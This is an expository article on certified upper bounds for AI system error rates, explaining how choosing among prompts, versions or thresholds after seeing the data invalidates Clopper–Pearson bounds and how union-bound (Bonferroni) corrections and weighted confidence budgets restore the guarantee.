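# Certified error bounds for a system chosen from a finite candidate set after seeing the data

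## Certified error bounds and how choosing a system can invalidate them

A certified error bound is an upper limit on a system's error rate, which a developer computes from a sample of labelled cases and publishes with the probability that the method gives a false limit. For example, a developer might run a content filter or a programming agent on 200 cases with known correct answers and conclude that its error rate in use is at most 8.3%, using a method that gives a false limit at most one time in twenty. The theory dates from the 1930s and needs little beyond the binomial distribution, but it requires the developer to choose the system before looking at the test results. Most developers instead test several versions, or several cutoffs for when the system should answer at all, and want a bound for whichever looks best. Choosing this way can make a false limit more likely than the published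 probability. Statisticians have several ways to restore the guarantee, which differ in exactly what they guarantee and how much data they need.

### One system and one sample

In the simplest case, a developer has a single candidate, meaning one fully specified system that could go into use, including its prompts and settings. The developer also has calibration data, which are n independent labelled cases from the population the system will meet in use. The candidate gets X of these cases wrong, so its observed error rate is X/n. Its true error rate, p, is the probability that it errs on a fresh case from that population. Nobody can observe p, because nobody has the whole population. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes the independence of the cases as the only unverifiable assumption in this setting, and everything below depends on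 it.

For a fixed candidate, each case behaves like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability p. The number of errors then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summing over j = 0, …, k.

A one-sided upper bound U is a number computed from X and n that satisfies P(p ≤ U) ≥ 1 − η for every value of p. Likewise, a one-sided lower bound L satisfies P(L ≤ p) ≥ 1 − η for every value of p. The permitted failure probability is η for a single bound and δ for the whole guarantee that the developer publishes. The two are equal when there is one candidate and one bound, but they differ when the guarantee uses several bounds.

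In these statements, the true rate p is fixed, while X, and therefore U, varies from one draw of the calibration data to the next. Once X is observed, a bound of 8.3% either lies above the true rate or it does not. The share of published certificates that are false can be much larger than η. Suppose the risk limit α, the highest error rate allowed in use, is 10%, and a team submits only systems with a true rate of 10.1%. Each system has at most a 5% chance of passing, but every certificate the team obtains is false.

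### The Clopper–Pearson bound

*The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) gives the standard construction, with charts for reading off the limits and planning sample size. U is the largest error rate u for which the probability of a count no higher than the observed one is at least η.

Suppose the candidate makes 10 errors in 200 cases, and η is 5%. A true rate of 5% would produce 10 or fewer errors about 58% of the time, so 5% stays in. A true rate of 10% would do so only 0.8% of the time, so 10% goes out. The boundary lies at 8.3%, where the probability is exactly 5%. In general U solves

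P(Bin(n, U) ≤ X) = η,

with U = 1 if every case was an error. The lower bound mirrors this, using the probability of a count at least as high as X, and comes to 2.7% in the example. Software usually gets the number from the beta distribution: U is its (1 − η) quantile with parameters X + 1 and n − X. *RubricWorld* (2026), which uses such bounds to decide whether to accept edits to the rubrics of automated graders, notes that this is only a way to compute the bound and involves no prior belief about the error rate.

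To prove that the bound works, fix the true rate p and let k* be the largest count for which P(X ≤ k*) is below η. The bound U falls below p exactly when X is k* or less, which has probability below η by the choice of k*. (If no such count exists, the bound is never false.) *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) makes the mirror-image argument for the success rate of missions carried out by AI agents, and stresses that it holds for every sample size and every true rate, with no large-sample approximation.

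The bound fails less often than its nominal rate because error counts are whole numbers. With 200 cases, 12 errors give a bound of 9.5% and 13 errors give 10.1%. If the true rate is 10%, the bound is too low only when there are 12 or fewer errors, which has probability 3.2%. MIT's *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015) proves that the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is conservative at every true rate.

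The usual interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, has no such guarantee. When the sample contains no errors, the interval contains only zero. The MIT notes show that even at a true rate of 50%, where the normal approximation should be most accurate, a nominal 95% interval from 40 cases misses the true rate more than 8% of the time. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. Cruder formulas are also valid for every sample size, but they give wider intervals. For 38 errors in 100 cases and a total failure probability of 10%, Langford gets an interval from 26% to 50% with one of these formulas and from 30% to 47% with the exact calculation.

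A developer with a risk limit α does not have to solve for U. The certificate is available exactly when U ≤ α, and *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent condition P(Bin(n, α) ≤ X) ≤ η. The developer therefore only has to check that the number of errors does not exceed a maximum. With 200 cases, a 10% limit and η = 5%, the candidate passes with 12 errors or fewer.

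### When the sample contains no errors

With X = 0 the equation for U can be solved by hand. The probability of no errors in n cases at rate u is (1 − u)^n. Setting this equal to η gives

U = 1 − η^(1/n).

If a system makes no errors on 100 cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 2.95%. For n error-free cases, the bound is at most ln(1/η)/n, because (1 − u)^n is at most e^(−un). When η = 5%, this is almost exactly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

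Turned around, the formula gives the smallest sample that could certify a limit α. The bound is at or below α when (1 − α)^n ≤ η. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − α) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln η / ln(1 − α).

At η = 5%, a limit of 10% requires at least 29 cases with no errors, a limit of 5% requires 59, a limit of 1% requires 299 and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. With one error, a 1% limit requires 473 cases instead of 299.

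A sample with no errors doesn't show how far the true error rate lies below the upper bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from estimating how often a language model produces harmful text. In a setting where sampling found no harmful outputs, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound was zero, which is a valid lower bound even without sampling.

### A hundred candidates and one lucky winner

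Now suppose the developer has 100 candidates, each with a true error rate of exactly 10%, and tests each on its own independent sample of 200 cases. The candidates are equally accurate, but the developer does not know that. A typical candidate makes 20 errors, give or take about 4. The developer keeps the one with the fewest errors.

Any given candidate has a 0.8% chance of making 10 errors or fewer. The chance that at least one of the hundred does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0081)^100, or about 56%. The smallest error count averages 10.2, which is an observed error rate of 5.1%, about half the true rate. If the winner makes 10 errors, the ordinary 95% bound is 8.3%, which is below its true error rate. The winner's bound is false whenever its count is 12 or less. This has probability 1 − (1 − 0.032)^100, or about 96%, although the method should fail at most 5% of the time. With a risk limit of 8.5%,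 which no candidate meets, the developer would issue a certificate more than half the time.

It does not take a hundred candidates to do damage. Writing K for the number of candidates, and keeping the other figures the same:

| K | Median of the smallest observed error rate | Probability that the winner's 95% bound is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 15% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 48% |
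| 100 | 5% | 96% |

Each of the hundred bounds, taken alone, still holds with its stated probability. On average about three of them are false, because their candidates made unusually few errors on the test examples. Picking the candidate with the fewest errors selects one of those. The proof above assumed a candidate fixed in advance, whose error count is binomial. The winner's count is the smallest of a hundred binomial counts, which has a much lower average. Langford therefore requires the developer to commit to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples. One repair is to compute simultaneous bounds, which are all true together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the bound for whichever candidate the developer picks is true with at least that probability.

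Statisticians call this selection bias the winner's curse. An observed score is the sum of true quality and luck, so sorting by score favours lucky candidates as well as good ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the size of the overstatement on a fresh selection set as (1 − h²) σ κ, where σ is the spread of the measured scores, κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, and h² is the share of the spread that reflects real differences between candidates. In the hundred-candidate example, h² is zero because there are no real differences, σ is 2.1 percentage points, and κ is about 2.5. The formula therefore predicts an overstatement of 5.3 points, compared with the exact binomial figure of 4.9.

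The example is close to a worst case. Real candidates differ in quality, and developers usually test them all on the same cases, so an easy sample raises every candidate's score and does less to set one apart. The effect still appears in real data. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, when it listed 173 models. By repeatedly redrawing the tasks and ranking the models again, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. That estimate is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

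The same thing happens inside a single team. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, consider developers who search automatically for better prompts, and distinguish which prompt scored best on the development cases from how well the deployed prompt will do on new ones. After a search, the winner's score establishes only the first. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias arises even though the underlying model never changes, because the same labels are used to choose the prompt and to report its performance.

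The bias can also work against the developer. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a team that selects the best-scoring model and then reuses the same test cases to check whether an update improves on it. The selected model's score is inflated by luck, so the update is compared with too high a baseline, which tends to make a false claim of improvement less likely. A certificate instead bounds the selected system's own error rate, and luck in the selection pushes that bound down, making the true error rate more likely to exceed it.

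### Systems that may decline to answer

Many systems do not have to answer every case. They give each output a confidence score, act on the output when the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise decline or pass the case to a person. The acceptance rate is the share of cases the system acts on, and the selective error is its error rate on those cases.

A system that answers fewer questions usually gets a smaller share of its answers wrong. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-5 mini factual questions about little-known subjects. When simply told to answer, it answered 97% of them and got 53% of those answers wrong. When instructed to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% and got 22% of those answers wrong. Ranking the answers by the model's stated confidence and keeping the top 56% gave a selective error of 32%.

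Certifying selective error takes no new mathematics. For a fixed threshold, the number of accepted cases is binomial, and Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, use the further fact that, given that t cases were accepted, the errors among them are binomial too, with t trials. So the Clopper–Pearson bound applies with t in place of n. Declining cases shrinks the sample behind the bound, however. Take one model, 200 calibration cases and three thresholds:

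| Threshold | Accepted cases | Acceptance rate | Errors among them | Observed selective error | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 180 | 90% | 18 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 0.80 | 120 | 60% | 6 | 5% | 9.6% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 7.2% |

With a risk limit of 10%, the lowest threshold fails and the other two pass. The developer would naturally choose 0.80, which keeps three times as many cases as 0.95, but that choice uses the labels. Each threshold accepts different cases and has its own selective error, so the three rows count as three candidates for the certificate, even though they use the same model. If there were only 6 errors at 0.80 by luck, the threshold was also selected because of that luck.

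Five prompts with twenty thresholds each make a hundred candidates. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same cases, so their errors are correlated and the winner's curse is milder than it was for a hundred separate samples.

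## The case for bounding every candidate at once

The simplest repair is to compute each candidate's upper bound so that it fails with probability at most δ/K instead of δ, where K is the number of candidates. By the union bound, all K bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The chosen candidate's bound therefore holds with at least that probability, however the developer made the choice.

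### The proof

The developer lists the candidates before seeing the calibration labels and numbers them from 1 to K. Candidate k has a true error rate p_k and an upper bound U_k, which is the Clopper–Pearson bound computed with η = δ/K. Because candidate k was on the list in advance, its error count is binomial, and the proof for a single fixed system gives

P(p_k > U_k) ≤ δ/K.

Each of the K bounds fails with probability at most δ/K, so the average number of false bounds over repeated draws of the calibration data is at most K × δ/K = δ. The number of false bounds is at least 1 whenever any bound is false, so the probability of at least one false bound is no larger than this average, and is therefore at most δ. This argument is the union bound, and statisticians call its use here the Bonferroni correction.

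If no bound is false, then p_k ≤ U_k for every candidate on the list, and that includes the pick. In one line:

P(p_pick > U_pick) ≤ P(p_k > U_k for some k) ≤ Σ P(p_k > U_k) ≤ δ.

The selection rule matters only for the first inequality, which needs nothing more than that the pick is on the list.

In the earlier example, a hundred systems all have a true error rate of 10%, and each is tested on its own 200 cases. Dividing δ = 5% equally among the hundred bounds allows each a failure probability of 0.05%. A bound then falls below 10% only if its system makes 7 errors or fewer, which has probability 0.0485%. The bound for the system with the fewest errors is therefore false about 4.7% of the time, compared with 96% without the correction. The correction also loosens the bounds, so a selected system with 10 errors has a bound of 12.2% instead of 8.3%.

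K must count every candidate the developer could have selected, including those that did badly. *Prequential E-Values for Selected-GP Near-Optimality Certificates* (2026), which certifies the result of a search over model settings, takes the union bound over all configurations the search could have returned. When a certificate uses several bounds per candidate, the union bound must cover all of them. *CP-Agent* (2026) does this for an agent for competitive programming. Each version of the agent includes its prompts, decoding parameters, a snapshot of its memory and a rule for when to stop or try again. The union bound runs over versions, steps, threshold grids and several quantities bounded at each step, so there are many more bounds than versions. The developer may then deploy the version with the highest certified chance of succeeding in time.

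### Candidates tested on the same cases

Candidates usually share one set of calibration cases, so their error counts are correlated. The proof still holds because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms are correlated. The expected number of false bounds is therefore still at most δ. The proof does require the calibration cases to be independent of one another.

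Dependence between the bounds affects how much of the permitted failure probability goes unused. Suppose there are a hundred bounds, each failing with probability exactly 0.05%. If the candidates are copies of one system, the bounds are all true or all false together, and the chance of any failure is 0.05%. If the failures are independent, the chance is 4.88%. Under any form of dependence, it cannot exceed 5%. Real candidates that share a model and a test set usually lie somewhere between copies and independent systems, so the correction is often stricter than necessary. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026), whose candidates' estimates share outcomes, simulates the largest error among the correlated estimates to try to make the correction less strict. This requires more assumptions than adding up probabilities.

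### Thresholds and random denominators

A threshold adds one complication, because the number of cases it accepts is itself random. Fix one threshold. Let T be the number of calibration cases it accepts and r its true selective error. Given that T = t, the Clopper–Pearson bound with t trials is valid, as before:

P(r > U | T = t) ≤ η for every t.

The certificate needs a statement that does not depend on t, and averaging supplies it:

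P(r > U) = Σ P(T = t) P(r > U | T = t) ≤ η Σ P(T = t) = η.

For each threshold, the developer can treat the observed number of accepted cases as if it had been fixed in advance. The developer then adds up the failure probabilities across the grid, which is valid even though a case accepted at 0.95 is also accepted at 0.80 and 0.50.

The sum includes t = 0, where the threshold accepts nothing. There is then no evidence about the error, so by convention U = 1, a bound that always holds. The same convention covers a threshold so high that no case in the whole population would reach it, for which the selective error has no natural definition.

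With three thresholds and δ = 5%, each bound gets η = 1.67%. For the model and the 200 calibration cases in the earlier example, the bounds become:

| Threshold | Accepted cases | Errors | Bound if the threshold was fixed in advance | Bound valid for any choice of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 180 | 18 | 14.5% | 15.8% |
| 0.80 | 120 | 6 | 9.6% | 11.1% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 7.2% | 9.7% |

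The feasible set consists of the candidates whose upper bound is at or below the risk limit. At a limit of 10%, the threshold of 0.80 is no longer feasible, and only 0.95 remains. The developer can still certify the system, but it will answer 20% of cases instead of 60%.

The feasible set would be empty at a limit of 9%. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) picks the lowest feasible threshold and, if there is none, sets the threshold to +∞, so that it selects no patients. Cieślak and Czyżewski likewise define the minimum over an empty set as +∞. A deployed system with an infinite threshold declines every case. The probability of deploying a threshold whose selective error exceeds the limit is still at most δ, because a developer who certifies nothing cannot issue a false certificate. If the developer also wants to certify the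 acceptance rate, they need a separate Clopper–Pearson bound, which counts all n cases as trials and uses part of δ.

Privacy research shows how easily people overlook the need for a correction. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any single record. To audit it, researchers score records and guess that those above a threshold were in the training data. Their success rate gives a lower bound on the leakage, and a bound above the promised limit would show that the model violates it. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found that in many published audits, researchers tried several thresholds and reported the best result as if it were the only one. Without correction, the audits it re-analysed exceeded the theoretical limits up to four times as often as the stated confidence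 level allowed. Few people had noticed, because most audits give bounds so far below the limit that even an inflated bound stays under it. With valid methods, including a union bound over a fixed grid, the lower bounds were 5% to 93% smaller.

### What lower bounds add

Upper bounds are enough to certify that the chosen candidate is safe, but they do not show whether another candidate was much better. To determine this, the developer also needs a lower bound L_k for each candidate. This makes 2K bounds, each with a failure probability of δ/(2K) if δ is split equally among them.

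Let b be the candidate with the lowest true error rate. When all 2K bounds hold, the pick's error rate is at most U_pick, and the best candidate's is at least L_b, which is at least the smallest lower bound on the list. Subtracting gives

p_pick − p_b ≤ U_pick − min L_k.

Suppose three prompts make 10, 16 and 30 errors on 200 cases, and the developer prefers the second because it costs a tenth as much to run. Each prompt needs an upper and a lower bound on its error rate, so splitting δ = 5% equally among the six bounds gives each a 0.83% chance of failing. The second prompt's upper bound is 13.8%, and the smallest lower bound, which belongs to the first prompt, is 2.0%. The second prompt is therefore at most 11.8 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three. This is much larger than the observed difference of 3 points because the guarantee has to cover the case where the second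 prompt's error rate is at its upper bound and the first prompt's is at its lower bound.

The same subtraction works for any two candidates. *Post-selection inference for network structure* (Auerbach, Auerbach and McKenzie, 2026) points out that the difference between two quantities with intervals [L, U] and [L′, U′] lies between L − U′ and U − L′, even if the researcher chose both after seeing the data. The candidates therefore differ if their intervals do not overlap, but may or may not be equal if the intervals overlap.

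Some comparisons need no extra bounds. A developer who always picks the candidate with the lowest upper bound knows that p_pick ≤ U_pick ≤ U_baseline, where the baseline is any system on the list, such as the one in use now. *StepCOPS* (2026), which selects among language-model policies by certifying a lower bound on their low-end scores, proves the corresponding result for lower bounds. It also stresses that the pick is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the baseline's certified bound, so the baseline may actually perform better than the pick.

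### Choosing a policy from logged data

The same argument has a longer history in a setting where nobody runs the candidates. A website that places advertisements logs each situation, the action taken and the result. Its engineers want to use only this log to choose among K new policies, which are rules for choosing an action. To evaluate a policy, they reweight the logged cases. If the old policy showed a certain ad with probability 0.2 and the new one would show it with probability 0.6, each logged case with that ad gets a weight of 3. The weighted average reward estimates what the new policy would have earned, and the same log yields an estimate for every candidate policy.

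Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, developed such methods for Bing's advertising auctions. They warn that a search for the best setting is likely to select one whose ordinary confidence interval is wrong. For a finite set of settings, they use the union bound to correct this. They credit the general idea of intervals that hold for every setting at once to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who extended it to infinite sets in 1968.

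A simple version shows where the logarithm of K comes from. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the engineers cap the weights so that no case counts more than R times. Capping can only lower the expected estimate, so it is safe when the aim is a lower bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, states that the estimate exceeds its expected value by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²/R²). Setting this equal to δ/K and solving for ε gives the margin to subtract from every estimate:

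ε = R √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) ).

K appears inside a logarithm because the probability of an error larger than the margin falls exponentially as the margin grows, so a small increase in the margin covers many more candidates. Going from 10 policies to 1,000 widens the margin by 37% at δ = 5%. *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces* (2026) has the same logarithmic factor and also attributes it to the union bound. StepCOPS bounds how far its pick can fall short of the best candidate, and part of that shortfall shrinks at the rate √(ln(K/δ)/n). Another part comes from any mismatch between the score it measures and the outcome that matters, and more calibration data does not reduce that part.

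Bottou and colleagues also recommend choosing the setting with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. This matters a lot in practice with logged data, because the log contains more evidence about some policies than others. The estimate for a policy that differs sharply from the old one may depend entirely on a few heavily weighted cases. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) shows that picking the highest estimate from a finite list can lead to large losses. Its lower bound chose better policies than the main alternatives on synthetic and real data. Its theorem bounds one fixed policy, so certifying the chosen policy still requires a union bound over the list. Thresholds raise a similar problem, since a threshold that accepts 10 cases can easily have no errors among them.

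Subtracting separate bounds to compare two policies gives an unnecessarily wide interval. Bottou and colleagues get much narrower intervals by estimating the difference directly and removing influences that affect both policies alike, such as the time of day or the season.

### Protection against choices nobody wrote down

In *Valid Post-Selection Inference*, Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) argue for simultaneous bounds mainly because they allow the analyst to choose by any rule. They consider linear regression, where an analyst selects the variables in a model and then reports confidence intervals for their coefficients. The analyst may choose by running an algorithm, by looking at plots, or by deciding afterwards that a variable predicts too little to be worth the cost of collecting it. One project can involve all of these. To correct for a particular selection rule, the analyst would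 have to specify it in advance for every eventuality and then follow it strictly. Berk and colleagues doubt that this happens much outside well-run clinical trials.

They widen all the intervals by a common factor, large enough that the intervals for every coefficient in every possible model hold simultaneously. The proof uses what they call the "significant triviality bound", which states that the largest error in the chosen model cannot exceed the largest error across all possible models. They compute the factor from the joint distribution of the estimates, assuming normally distributed errors, instead of adding up failure probabilities.

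Berk and colleagues concede that this is conservative for any particular selection procedure, but they give several reasons to accept the wider intervals. Analysts can change their minds, improvise or try several methods without invalidating the result. Narrower intervals are valid only under tightly controlled conditions, and much applied work probably involves more looking at the data than researchers report. They also suspect that unacknowledged selection contributes to the large number of published findings that other researchers cannot reproduce. Analysts who find the intervals too wide can narrow them by restricting the list of models before they see the outcomes.

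The same argument applies to a developer who runs an automatic search over prompts, reads some transcripts, drops a prompt because its answers sound rude, and finally picks the cheaper of two finalists. No formula describes that procedure, and the developer might have acted differently on another sample. Simultaneous bounds are looser than necessary for a developer who did follow one simple rule. But a customer or regulator who reads the certificate usually cannot check which rule the developer followed, and with simultaneous bounds they don't need to.

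Auerbach and colleagues prove that the choice may even depend on data from outside the calibration set, however closely related to the main sample. For a developer, that could include running costs, user complaints or results on another benchmark. They study social and economic networks, where researchers often pick out groups by eye or with a clustering algorithm. In one simulated network, every pair of members had the same chance of being linked, but a clustering algorithm still found a "core" of 12 members. The ordinary 95% interval for the share of linked pairs was 11% to 31% inside the core and 2% to 3% in the rest of the network, so anyone who took the groups as given would have reported a structure that did not exist.

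### Why nothing weaker protects against every choice

Simultaneous bounds are sufficient for a valid choice by any rule. Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, prove that they are also necessary. For a list fixed before anyone sees the data, and for any set of bounds, two statements are equivalent:

1. Under every selection rule, the pick's bound is true with probability at least 1 − δ.
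2. All the bounds are true together with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof at the start shows that the second statement implies the first. For the other direction, Kuchibhotla and colleagues construct an adversarial rule that picks a candidate with a false bound if there is one, and any candidate otherwise. Under this rule, the pick's bound is true exactly when all the bounds are true. If the first statement holds for every rule, it holds for this one, and the second statement follows. They remark that the argument uses only set theory, not regression, so it also applies to error rates.

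Nobody could follow the adversarial rule without knowing the true error rates, but ordinary rules can have the same effect. In the example of a hundred equally good systems, the system with the fewest errors has the lowest bound, and because the true rates are all the same, its bound is false whenever any bound is. Choosing the best score is then as harmful as choosing adversarially. Berk and colleagues find a similar worst case in regression, when the analyst searches for the most significant coefficient. Ordinary rules are less likely to do this much harm when candidates differ widely in quality, because many of the false bounds will belong to poor candidates that no sensible developer would pick. The developer then accepts a looser bound in exchange for protection that is never used.

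The equivalence concerns the probability of failure over all draws of the data, whichever candidate the developer picks. As Kuchibhotla and colleagues point out, it gives no guarantee for the draws in which a particular candidate is picked. For instance, whenever the best of the hundred systems makes 7 errors or fewer, its corrected bound is false, but such draws are rare enough that the 5% limit still holds.

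The theorem requires simultaneous bounds, and the union bound is only one way to get them. A less strict division of δ would be enough if the failures always overlapped, but a small example shows that they may not. Five classifiers each have one fixed answer, so the first labels every case A, the second labels every case B, and so on up to E. Each label is correct for 9.99% of the population, and the remaining cases have other labels, so every classifier has a true error rate of 90.01%. The developer has two calibration cases and δ = 5%, which leaves 1% for each bound.

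A classifier with no errors on two cases gets an upper bound of 1 − √0.01 = 90%, which is false because its true error rate is slightly higher. With one or two errors, its bound is above 99% and true. A classifier's bound is therefore false only when both cases carry its label, which has probability 0.0999², or 0.998%. Two classifiers cannot both be right about the same case, so at most one bound can be false. The probability that some bound is false is therefore exactly the sum of the five individual probabilities, 4.99%. Whenever there is a false bound, a developer who picks the classifier with the fewest errors will pick the classifier it belongs to.

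Label frequencies closer to 10% would bring the total failure probability arbitrarily close to 5%. If the developer allowed each bound 1.1% instead of 1%, slightly different frequencies would push the total to almost 5.5%. Unequal shares would not help, because the failure probabilities here add up. Without some knowledge of how the failures overlap, the developer cannot safely let the shares sum to more than δ.

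## How the confidence budget is divided

Any division of δ within this limit is valid, equal or not, provided the developer fixes it before seeing the calibration labels. A larger share makes a bound tighter by allowing it to fail more often, but leaves less of δ for the other bounds. For this reason, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls δ a "confidence budget".

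### The summation rule

Suppose a certificate uses M bounds, and the developer allows bound i to fail with probability η_i. The shares η_1, …, η_M are non-negative, do not depend on the calibration data, and add up to at most δ. The proof for equal shares also works for unequal shares, because the union bound limits the probability that at least one bound fails to Σ η_i, which is at most δ. Equal division is the special case η_i = δ/M.

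A candidate can have a share of zero, but its upper bound is then 1, so it can never pass. Shares that add up to less than δ are valid but make the bounds looser than necessary.

*Occam's hammer* states the rule for any collection of "bad events", each with a level that limits its probability. One certificate can therefore combine bounds on the error rate, the acceptance rate and the average running cost.

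### Counting the statements

With several kinds of choice, the developer can divide the budget in stages. Suppose an agent has 5 versions, each with 20 thresholds and up to 4 attempts at a task, and the developer wants an upper and a lower bound on the error rate for every combination. Dividing δ by 5, then by 20, then by 4 and then by 2 gives each bound δ/800, which is 0.00625% when δ = 5%. The order of the stages makes no difference, because the divisor is the number of statements that must all be true. If the risk limit is 5% and there are no errors, a bound with this share needs 189 cases to pass, compared with 59 for a single bound that has the whole budget.

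Published methods divide the confidence budget by the same kind of count. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, built a system for medical question answering that decides when to trust an answer on which several samples agree. They calibrate separately for questions on which the samples agreed at once and those on which they agreed only after discussion. With 20 grid points for each group, δ = 5% is split across 40 tests, so each gets 0.125%. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, consider a company that wants to text the customers most likely to respond, without harming other outcomes. Their basic joint bounds divide the budget by a number proportional to the number of policies times the number of outcomes to protect.

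A developer can easily count too few statements. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) certifies when a language model should answer a reasoning problem. It tests ten cutoffs on one confidence score, each with a 1% failure probability, for a total of 10%. A second confidence score has its own grid of ten cutoffs. If a developer calibrated both scores and deployed whichever accepted more answers, there would be 20 statements, and the total failure probability could reach 20%. The paper warns that its 10% does not cover several scores, models or compute budgets together.

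Counting duplicate rules separately can also make the number of candidates too high. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of scoring a model's answers to mathematics problems. Some scorers rate every step of a solution, and the researchers combine these ratings in four ways, with six cutoffs for each combination, which makes 24 rules. A scorer that gives the whole answer a single number produces the same result under all four combinations, so it has only six distinct rules. At the paper's risk limit of 1.5%, with δ = 5% and no errors, certification requires 317 accepted cases with six rules and 409 with 24.

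Rules can share one part of the confidence budget only if they are identical by construction. Two rules that accept the same cases in the calibration sample may still behave differently on new cases, so each needs its own share.

### Grids of different sizes

Suppose system A has 5 thresholds and system B has 95. The developer can give each of the 100 statements 0.05%. Alternatively, the developer can split the budget equally between the two systems, then equally among each system's thresholds. Each threshold of A then gets 0.5% and each threshold of B gets 0.026%. With K candidates, this second method gives each of candidate k's m_k thresholds δ/(K m_k).

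Both divisions add up to 5%, but they favour different systems. With a 5% risk limit and no errors, equal shares require 149 accepted cases at any threshold. Dividing by system first reduces this to 104 for A and raises it to 161 for B. The second division makes sense if the developer considers the two systems equally promising and does not want B's finer grid to loosen A's bounds.

Using A's divisor for both systems would exceed the budget, because the hundred shares of 0.5% would add up to 50%. Using B's divisor for both would be safe, but the shares would add up to only 2.6%, leaving almost half of the budget unused.

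### Unequal shares and the Occam's razor bound

It is often convenient to write the shares as fractions of the budget. Candidate j receives δw_j, where the weights w_j are non-negative and add up to at most 1. Its upper bound then solves

P(Bin(n, U_j) ≤ X_j) = δw_j,

where X_j is its number of errors. In learning theory this is the Occam's razor bound. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) describes the same substitution as a general recipe. Any bound for a classifier fixed in advance becomes valid for a classifier chosen from the data when δw_j replaces δ.

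Researchers usually call the weights a "prior", though the proof doesn't require them to reflect beliefs about which candidate is best. The developer can set them according to hunches, running costs or results on other data. If the candidates with the most weight turn out to be poor, the bounds for the good candidates will be looser but still valid.

Take 100 candidates with δ = α = 5%, and suppose the candidate to be certified makes no errors. It passes when (1 − α)^n ≤ δw_j, so the required number of cases is

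n ≥ [ln(1/δ) + ln(1/w_j)] / −ln(1 − α).

The developer could divide the budget equally, or give half to one favourite and divide the other half among the remaining 99.

| Candidate | Share of δ | Failure probability | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any candidate, equal division | 1/100 | 0.05% | 149 |
| The favourite | 1/2 | 2.5% | 72 |
| Each of the other 99 | 1/198 | 0.025% | 162 |

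Each halving of a candidate's share of the confidence budget adds only about 13.5 cases to the number it needs. The favourite, with half the budget, therefore needs 72 cases instead of the 59 it would need with the whole budget. This is 77 fewer than it would need under equal division. The other candidates each get roughly half the share they would have under equal division, so each needs 13 more cases.

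The favourite can also make more errors and still pass. With 149 cases and equal division, a candidate passes only if it makes no errors. With half of the budget, the favourite can make two. If its true error rate is 2%, its chance of passing rises from 5% to 43%. But if the favourite fails, the developer has no certificate, because each of the other candidates needs at least 162 cases to pass.

Langford computes an exact interval of 30% to 47% for a single candidate that makes 38 errors in 100 cases. If the candidate receives only a tenth of the confidence budget, the interval widens to 26% to 51%.

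The example of the five classifiers showed that equal shares cannot safely be made larger. Similarly, Langford proves that for any weights there is a problem in which the classifier with the fewest errors has a true error rate at or above its bound with probability at least δ − δ², which is 4.75% at δ = 5%. In this problem, each candidate has a true error rate at which its bound fails about as often as its share allows, and the candidates' errors are independent.

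### Lists without an end

Weights can add up to 1 even if there are infinitely many of them. One choice is w_j = 1/(j(j + 1)), which gives the first candidate half of the budget, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. Each weight equals 1/j − 1/(j + 1), so the intermediate terms cancel and the total is 1. Another choice is w_j = 6/(π²j²). With such weights, a developer doesn't have to decide in advance how long the candidate list will be, provided that no candidate's content or position in the list depends on the calibration labels.

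The number of extra cases an open-ended list requires depends on how quickly the weights fall. With w_j = 1/(j(j + 1)) and the same 5% limits, the hundredth candidate needs 239 error-free cases, compared with 149 under equal division among a hundred. If each weight were half the previous one, it would need 1,410. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* describes 1/(j(j + 1)) as almost as flat as possible. The flatter choice 1/j can't be used because those weights add up to infinity.

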